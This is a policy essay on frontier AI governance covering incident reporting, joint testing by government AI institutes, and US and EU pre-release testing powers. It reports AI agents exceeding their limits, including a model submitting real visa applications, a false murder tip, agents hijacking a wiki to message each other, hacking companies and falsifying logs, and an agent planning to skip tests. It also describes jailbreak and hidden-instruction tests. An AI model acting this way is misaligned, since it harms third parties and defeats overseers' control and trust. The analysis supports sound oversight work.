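Anthropic's October disclosure concerned a smaller mistake. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

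Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and told the State Department about the applications on 8 October. Anthropic published an account the next day. By then, the White House's task force on AI had told the company that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the public as well as the affected organisations.

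Since nobody was hurt, no law clearly required Anthropic to report. The company came forward after its own review, so it seems most likely that it first contacted officials out of concern for its reputation. Government pressure may have affected how soon it published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted its models' access to live websites during tests.

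### Late disclosures and an unexpected search

OpenAI disclosed another incident only after outside researchers had discovered it. In the spring, its agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI then filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI broke the EU's rule against undue delay.

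Two other cases suggest that companies tend to wait. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after learning that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that it sent the message to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said that it should have shared its early findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

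The Hugging Face announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, and it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies. Neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. The incidents might have stayed hidden without another developer's public disclosure.

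### What GovAI would change

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by developers, hacked companies and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, so the public's reliance on these sources suggests that the rules in those jurisdictions had important gaps.

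To help authorities discover incidents, GovAI would extend the duty to report to near misses and to anything a model does during training, evaluation or internal use. The takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July would probably have qualified. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, officials would have heard about it by 8 July, the day the agents got out again, and would hardly have had time to stop the break-in. A report on the events of late May would have given them about six weeks, and OpenAI's managers would have had to find out what the agents were doing in order to write it.

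GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. With these, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own instead of waiting for OpenAI to make the connection. The European Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A worker who saw what OpenAI's staff saw in May could now use one of these channels.

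A second gap is that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation even after a reported incident, and that OpenAI decided what METR could examine. GovAI proposes making independent investigations mandatory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying which data developers must keep.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains why records of an agent's tool use and reasoning matter. Tools such as browsers can play a large part in an incident, and the agent's written reasoning can reveal what it was trying to do. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Because the agents in the Hugging Face attack reportedly falsified some of their logs, developers would need to store copies where agents can't alter them.

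In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and the later SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 at the time, but Mission Local reports that they have since called for strengthening SB 53.

GovAI is still concerned that lessons don't reliably reach other developers. GovAI would require a developer to plan repairs, have someone check that it made them, and ensure that others in the industry hear what it learned. Anthropic's experience supports the need for such checks. The Hugging Face breach had shown what could happen when agents under test reached live systems, but reading about another company's failure evidently wasn't enough to make Anthropic's own tests safe. Its model filed 19 visa applications in August, after the breach.

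These duties would produce many more reports. AISI might have filed 19 from one exercise, most of them about the same agent, unless the rules let it combine related events, as the EU's rules for banks do.

### The demand from Washington

The White House responded much more firmly to the visa applications than to the Hugging Face breach. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, the task force that had spoken to Anthropic, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" and said it would not tolerate late notification. Curi and colleagues note that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

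The statement has little legal force. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. The statement referred to an agreement with leading developers, but the White House accord they signed in September is voluntary. A company that ignored the demand might anger the government but would not clearly be breaking a law.

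In mid-October, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process through which companies would tell the federal government about break-ins and other incidents. A day later, three agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Hoefer notes that these practices are voluntary.

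The government had delivered written advice within about a week of its demand, but the reporting process had only been assigned, not set up. On 30 November, according to Fischer and Presta, companies still decided how, when and what to report. In the United States, still only the states imposed binding reporting duties, and no agent breakout had clearly met their definition of a critical safety incident.

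Michael said that the government could use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate with it, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. For a developer with many foreign customers, losing the right to export would cost far more than California's fine of up to $1 million. But "cooperation" is vague, so a company can't easily tell whether a report two weeks late, or a political dispute unrelated to safety, would count as a failure to cooperate.

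To encourage reporting, the task force has also urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a request doesn't protect a company from state prosecutors or from claims by people its model has harmed.

### Sharing between companies

Developers also have a private way to warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices, lists three subjects it covers:

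- vulnerabilities and other flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without authorisation
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

In November 2025 it was unclear how companies used the arrangement. The software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited would seem to fit the first subject, and the agents' ability to attack together would fit the third. The second fits less well because it concerns people who attack models, and in these incidents the models attacked other people's systems.

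The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that useful information must reach the right people in time, and includes autonomous action and loss of control among the risks it covers. There is some reason to doubt that this happened in summer 2026. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but Anthropic searched its old evaluation runs after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI sent a private warning before July, it doesn't seem to have led Anthropic to the intrusions.

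A private exchange lets companies share technical details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it, without telling criminals how to exploit it or alarming customers. But the agreement covers only companies, so the State Department and the Philadelphia police receive no information through it. It also doesn't help an authority find out which developer broke a rule. Warnings about dangerous capabilities may intensify competition, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

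### Blame-free reports or penalties

Anthropic's experience in October supports the case for protecting companies that report. It found the visa applications itself and told the government, which responded with a public statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of its systems. Another developer that finds something similar may conclude that it is better off keeping quiet. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

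The delays in the Medicare and Gemini cases support the opposite view, because neither company faced a clear penalty for waiting. Publicity about the Hugging Face incident also led Anthropic to search 141,000 runs, where it found three intrusions. If OpenAI had reported the incident only to a regulator, those intrusions might still be unknown.

Whether a penalty or a safe harbour works better probably depends on how likely outsiders are to discover the incident. Suppose, as in the earlier reporting dilemma, that reporting costs 1 and the penalty for concealment is 4. If agents have taken over a public website and the chance of discovery is 60%, the expected penalty is 2.4, so the company reports. If staff stop the agents inside the company's own network and the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is only 0.2, so the company conceals the incident. To make it report, the penalty would have to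 rise above 20, or a safe harbour could cut the cost of reporting below 0.2.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest using protection mainly for internal near misses and penalties mainly for incidents that reach other people's systems. A reporting deadline could connect the two. A company would keep its protection if it reported within three days, even with incomplete facts, but would lose it if it waited until a journalist called. Under this rule, OpenAI would have lost protection in the Medicare case.

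Protection could also excuse bad decisions, such as letting a test continue after an alarm. One way to limit this would be to protect only companies that give independent investigators full access, including to records of what managers knew and when. OpenAI kept those questions out of METR's investigation, perhaps because the answers could have been used against it. A company that could not be fined over its answers would have less reason to withhold them, though it might still worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

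## Testing models jointly: the international network of government institutes

An incident report comes too late to stop a release. If Developers A and B have agreed to hold back dangerous models until outside testers have finished, both must accept the testers' results, even when the developers are based in different countries. Since November 2024, ten governments have worked on this problem through a network of public institutes that test AI.

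The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with separate work on synthetic content, system testing and risk assessment. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, notes that the network had not settled who would chair it between the Paris summit in February 2025 and that July.

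In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network now concentrates on how to measure AI well, though its members have different reasons for wanting this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

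The network can't make a company submit a model for testing, and no government has to act on its results.

### Three joint exercises

The institutes have tested models together three times, mainly to compare their methods.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two models as agents in fraud and data leak tests; two others in hacking tests |
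| **Tasks** | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; two sets of hacking tasks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
| **Languages** | 14 for general knowledge | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| **Who ran the tests** | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore for languages, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan; UK for hacking | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
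| **Grading** | Automatic comparison with known answers | For the harm prompts, a judge model and people | For fraud and data leaks, two judge models and people; for hacking, an automatic check |

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used American code.

The first exercise used easy public tests, but the three institutes still got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. When the institutes compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had allowed different amounts of text for reasoning and used different rules to extract the final answer. After they corrected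 for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The model scored 73.3 on the reading test when the UK ran it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the US did. No team had made a mistake, but the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two kept theirs basic.

The second exercise tested whether two models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English, and those against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) were the weakest.

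The judge model disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Even a low rate of disagreement can hide serious errors. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge disagreed with people about acceptability in just 10% of cases, but it caught only 41 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In a French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret revealed it by replying that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge counted the secret as safe.

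The human graders also disagreed with each other. French and English graders saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought they contained enough detail to be useful to an offender. Another prompt asked for help infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poems. The Canadian graders considered it invalid because that copyright had already expired in Canada.

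The institutes agreed on their prompts for the hacking tests before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) found that this saved time afterwards.

### Agents that commit fraud or leak data

The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools and carry out a series of steps. The network published the first results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

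Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks. Every agent received the same tasks in translation, with simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user was honest, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data elsewhere. In a third group, the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to email someone who shared a name with another contact. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful request, ignore the hidden instruction, or handle the ambiguous request safely.

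The larger model, Model A, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller Model B averaged 23%. The best result for any kind of harm in the second exercise had been about 99%, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. When asked in English, both agents refused to trick customers of a Kenyan payment service into changing their PINs, but they carried out the same request in Telugu.

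Agents sometimes passed a test even though their safeguards hadn't worked. In Farsi, they often began a harmful task but failed to finish because they couldn't operate the translated tools. They also seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi, but the Canadian team suspected they were just worse at following them. The team expects these models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

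The two judge models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% in individual languages. The judges were usually too lenient. One task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and they classified it as harmless.

However, the direction of the error depended on the task. On openly harmful English requests, Japan's graders passed 49% of one agent's attempts and a judge model passed 66%. On tasks with hidden instructions, the graders passed 66% and the same judge passed only 26%. An average over both kinds of task would hide much of this disagreement.

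Replacing the judge models with people wouldn't remove all the variation. The country appendices give different scores for what seem to be the same English runs. Japan reported that Model B passed 28% of 25 ambiguous tasks, while Australia reported 12%, a difference of four tasks. Australia blamed the low score mainly on tool failures, so the two teams may have treated those failures differently.

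### Agents that hack

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two other models, E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. They started with the same settings: ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, access to two programming tools, and a temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) of 0.7. They then changed one setting at a time.

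| What differed | Result |
|---|---|
| Set of tasks | E solved 67.5% of the easier set, Intercode, and 10.5% of the harder one, Cybench; F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on how to reason lowered E's Intercode score to about 62%, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect overall |
| Temperature | E's average Intercode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings; F's barely changed |
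| Token limit | Doubling it produced almost no additional successes |
| Tools | Removing one lowered scores somewhat, but agents usually found a way around the loss |
| Attempts | E solved 49% of Intercode tasks in some attempts and failed them in others; for F the share was 57% |

The temperature result shows how hard it is to hold a setting constant. F's other settings prevented it from producing very unlikely words, while E had no such limit, so the same temperature could produce more random behaviour in E. The report names F as the sensitive model in its closing recommendations, apparently by mistake.

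Some failures had little to do with the models. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because the instructions listed the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. A tester who didn't read the logs could wrongly conclude from a broken test that a model was harmless.

### One model, two scores

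Suppose that institutes X and Y test Developer B's model on the same 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 20 of them. It solves each of another 40 in one attempt out of five. For another 19, the result depends on the set-up. Ten need a tool that Y doesn't provide, the model gives up on five unless the prompt tells it to persist, and it solves four but writes the answer in a format that Y's grader can't read. The last 21 are too hard for it.

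| Set-up | Tasks scored as solved |
|---|---|
| Y's test, with one attempt | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| Allow ten attempts and count any success | 56 |
| Add the missing tool | 66 |
| Tell the model to persist | 71 |
| Accept answers in any format | 75 |

Y reports a score of 28%, while X, which makes all four changes, reports 75%. Allowing more attempts makes the biggest difference, because a model that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. These numbers are invented, but all four kinds of difference appeared in the exercises.

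If A and B have agreed to hold back any model that scores above 50%, B can release this one if Y tests it but not if X does. X's set-up probably better reflects what a patient attacker could do. Y's might better predict how often an ordinary user would succeed at the first attempt.

### What the institutes agree on

The network set out eight areas of agreement in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

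- decide what they want to learn before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings that fit the purpose, such as a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test
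- consider other languages and cultures.

Members left five questions open. They agreed that report templates could be useful but not on how flexible the templates should be. They also asked whether every test needs a "risk model", an explanation of how what the test measures could lead to harm.

Three institutes addressed the other questions in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications, since those are what people use. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones. Canada's contribution was *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by its industry department, ISED. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions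 in AI measurement* (2026), it favours openness except for dangerous test questions and methods for defeating safeguards.

The network also published its first detailed guidance that month, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way, but may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. They should tune the prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test and overestimate the models. They should also check automated graders against human judgements.

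But the guidance doesn't cover how to test agents or safeguards, or how to interpret results. Developers A and B would need guidance on all three, since their agreement depends on whether outsiders can defeat a model's safeguards and what happens if they do. The members plan to work on agents next. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no fourth joint exercise.

### How a testing practice gains legal force

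The guidance is not binding. To turn it into a formal international standard, countries would have to take it to a body such as ISO or the IEC, which jointly develop AI standards. National standards organisations send experts to draft the text and then vote on it. The resulting standard would still be voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract required it. World Trade Organization rules would give it some weight, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

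European law offers a stronger incentive to follow standards. The Commission can ask the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard" for a particular law. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that they don't. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough.

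This makes following the standard much easier than defending a different approach, and it gives the people who draft the standard a lot of influence. If the standard allowed one attempt per hacking task, a developer could meet it with the lower score in the example above.

An international standard doesn't automatically create this presumption. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate doesn't establish that a particular system complies with the AI Act.

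In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. If suitable standards aren't available, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", and following these also creates a presumption of conformity.

The 2023 request didn't cover the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Until a harmonised standard exists for those duties, developers can rely on the Code of Practice. NAAIMES notes that the Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The network's guidance could help the AI Office decide what that means in practice, which is probably the most direct way for the guidance to gain legal effect.

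### What mutual recognition would need

If the UK tests Developer B's model and the EU wants to accept the result, the two authorities first need to agree on what the score means. A threshold of 50% can't be interpreted without knowing the number of attempts, the tools, the prompting and the grading rules. The EU could accept the test result and still apply its own threshold, but it could safely accept the UK's approval only if the thresholds matched.

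The EU also has to trust the testers. ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for laboratory competence, and accreditation bodies in many countries recognise each other's decisions about which laboratories meet it. For frontier AI, an accreditor could give several institutes the same model and see whether their scores agree. The institutes did something similar in their first joint exercise, and their scores on school maths differed by 6.5 percentage points.

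Expertise is scarce too. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the third exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A smaller country would probably have to rely on someone else's laboratory. The AI Act allows this for high-risk systems by letting testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU do the work of European ones, but it has no matching arrangement for frontier models.

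Sharing information is likely to be the hardest problem. The joint exercises relied mostly on public tests and on models that were already available, so the institutes could share almost everything. A serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would involve questions that nobody should publish, and perhaps an unreleased model that B doesn't want competitors to learn about. If the test questions leak, developers may train on them, which would make later scores unreliable.

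The EU would therefore have to accept a result that it could not fully reproduce. One compromise is to let a few cleared European experts inspect the logs in Britain and repeat a sample of the tasks. That would require legal protection for B's secrets and a promise not to pass them to European companies. Governments test unreleased models under national arrangements, which the network doesn't replace.

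### Testing without the power to act

In the game between A and B, the network can raise p, the chance of detecting a deviation, but it cannot punish a deviation by withdrawing access, because it has none to withdraw. The penalty L is therefore zero unless a government or customer acts on a bad result.

The network could still make penalties imposed by others more effective. Suppose L is 3 and B may choose which institute tests its model. Institute X's test exposes weakened safeguards 50% of the time, and institute Y's only 20%. B chooses Y, so pL is 0.6 and B gains by deviating. If the network helps Y match X's methods, pL rises to 1.5, which is enough for B to comply if it expects A to do the same. Shared methods could also reduce duplicate testing.

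Any such effect is probably small so far. The network's guidance is only a few months old and leaves out safeguards, and the joint exercises took place after the developers had decided to release their models. There are some signs of voluntary uptake. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, cites the second exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). But developers that read the reports to improve their tests are not the ones most likely to cheat.

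The exercises don't damage a careless developer's reputation either. The second report names the two models but doesn't say which score belongs to which, and the third names no models. This makes sense for research on methods, and the samples were often too small for a fair ranking. With larger tests, the network could publish scores under the models' names, and customers might then penalize developers for low scores even if governments don't. The network wouldn't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public. Developers that keep their weights private could refuse to cooperate, so the most open companies might get the most bad publicity.

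## Who may test a model before release: United States and European arrangements

A government that wants to test a model before release needs the developer to give it access. American developers do this voluntarily. The European Union can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, but its powers are better suited to models already on the market.

### The American testing agreements

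The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models for the US government but can't compel developers to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. One of those is national security, which became CAISI's main concern in 2025.

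On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also supply versions with some or all safeguards removed.

This last provision strongly affects what a test can reveal. Suppose Developer B's model can carry out 60 of 100 simulated attacks, but its safeguards block 55 of those. A tester who receives only the finished product sees five successes and can't distinguish the model from one that is bad at hacking. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and carry out all 60.

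CAISI cannot stop a release, however badly a model performs in its tests. The results can still influence a developer that wants to know about problems or fears what the government might do with them. A developer that expects a damaging result can decline to submit the model.

### The June executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that such models greatly reduce the time hackers need to prepare an attack. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on models with this kind of ability, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets out a voluntary procedure:

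1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies had until 1 August to do this, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes.
2. **Classification.** A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
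3. **Government access.** If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose these partners together. They receive the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
5. **Wider release.** The developer needs no approval. The order expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

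The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If Developer A plans to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. If the public release follows on 15 October, the government could have had the model for 44 days. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a single day would also comply with the order. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE.

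The procedure tests the model and also gives defenders a head start. If A's model can find holes in hospital software, the hospitals' suppliers would want to use it before criminals do. The order also creates a clearinghouse to check newly found vulnerabilities and distribute repairs, and it calls for tools to be made available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures could reduce the damage from a dangerous model even though nobody can block its release. But they do little to stop B from skipping the procedure, because B would lose nothing by doing so.

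NIST's centre has the testing agreements, but the order gives NIST only a consulting role in the procedure, so it doesn't decide which models are covered. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to demand equal treatment if the government examined its model for a month and a competitor's for an afternoon. The absence of a licence doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available either. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access during the June 2026 suspension.

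### The August framework

The government has not published the framework that details steps 2 to 4. On his personal website, Goryachev writes that the government had finished it by early August, that it is entirely voluntary, and that four companies helped review the rules. It reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The government and everyone else can download an open model on the day of its release, so defenders get no head start.

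On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepts that some parts may have to stay secret for national security or confidentiality reasons.

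The signatories worry about public accountability because the government gets early access to very powerful technology and might use that position to restrict what everyone else can have. They also think that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. They add that Congress can't write good laws on the subject without knowing what the administration already does.

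The complaint about smaller developers is also relevant to deviation from the framework. If Developer C has never seen the framework, it can't tell whether its practice falls short, and its competitors can't tell whether C is knowingly ignoring the rules or doesn't know them.

### What the European Union can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a formal request.

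If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a connection that lets software use the model) or other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to test the model.

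Suppose B reports that outside testers failed to defeat its model's safeguards. B hasn't said how many attempts they made, so the AI Office asks for the logs under Article 91. If B sends only a summary, the Commission can demand access to the model under Article 92 and have its own experts repeat the test. If they find a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require better safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

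| | CAISI agreements | June order and August framework | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Agreement with each developer | Published order, unpublished framework | Published law |
| **May the developer refuse?** | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine |
| **Who examines the model?** | CAISI | Federal government; the NSA's director decides what is covered | AI Office or independent experts |
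| **When?** | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to partners | When information is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| **Subject** | Capabilities and security | Advanced hacking ability | Compliance and systemic risks |
| **Can a bad result keep a model off the market?** | No | No | Yes, in the EU |

The main weakness of the AI Office's powers is timing. Developers don't need its approval to release a model, and because the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, a developer could contest a demand to test a model it hasn't yet offered in the EU. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must write a report on a model's risks before releasing it, so the AI Office could discover a problem early. But it would then have to request information, consider the answers and arrange access while customers were already using the model.

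Even a careful AI Office needs enough experts to use its powers. B knows or can guess how many models the office can examine in a year. If the office has the staff to test only one release in ten, the threat of a test deters B much less than the text of Article 92 suggests.

### How much an outside tester may see

The Code of Practice also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators must receive appropriate access, but the Code doesn't define how much access is enough. A developer could say that a week of ordinary conversations with the model is appropriate, while the evaluator could say the same of a month with a version without safeguards and access to the model's written reasoning.

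The British defence think tank RUSI has tried to strengthen this argument. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue that developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The study draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers only closed models, and considers private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government testers.

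Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is complete and includes the model's weights, design, training data and development records.

Their Access–Risk Matrix is more detailed. It compares six types of access, from asking questions to inspecting the model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on, with seven security risks:

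- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The study gives each combination of access and risk an indicative severity rating. It then matches the risks with protective measures and assigns each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. The example entry below, for access to a model's internals and the risk of theft, uses invented details but follows the structure of the matrix and its safeguards.

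| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | An evaluator may inspect the weights of B's model for two weeks |
| Risk | An intruder breaks into the evaluator's network and copies them |
| Severity | High, because anyone with a copy can run the model without safeguards |
| Technical measure | B lets the evaluator work only on B's computers, which block downloads of the weights |
| Procedural measure | B and the evaluator review the access logs daily, and B closes the accounts after two weeks |
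| Contractual measure | The evaluator must report a suspected break-in within 24 hours |

If the evaluator could only ask the model questions, an intruder in the evaluator's network would have no weights to copy. The evaluation would also reveal less, as in the example of the 60 attacks.

The matrix could also help outsiders judge a refusal to give testers access. At present B can cite security whenever it wants to keep testers away from something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether the concern is genuine. If B and its competitors had accepted the same list of risks and safeguards, an evaluator with all the safeguards in place could ask B to explain what danger remained. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to share definitions of access levels because two tests are easier to compare if the testers could see the same things.

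Outside testers do pose a security risk, because an unreleased frontier model is very valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and a small evaluator is probably easier to break into than Google. But developers also have a commercial interest in treating them as one, and Google supported the project.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also involves outside auditors. Trump signed the two-page agreement on 29 September 2026 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

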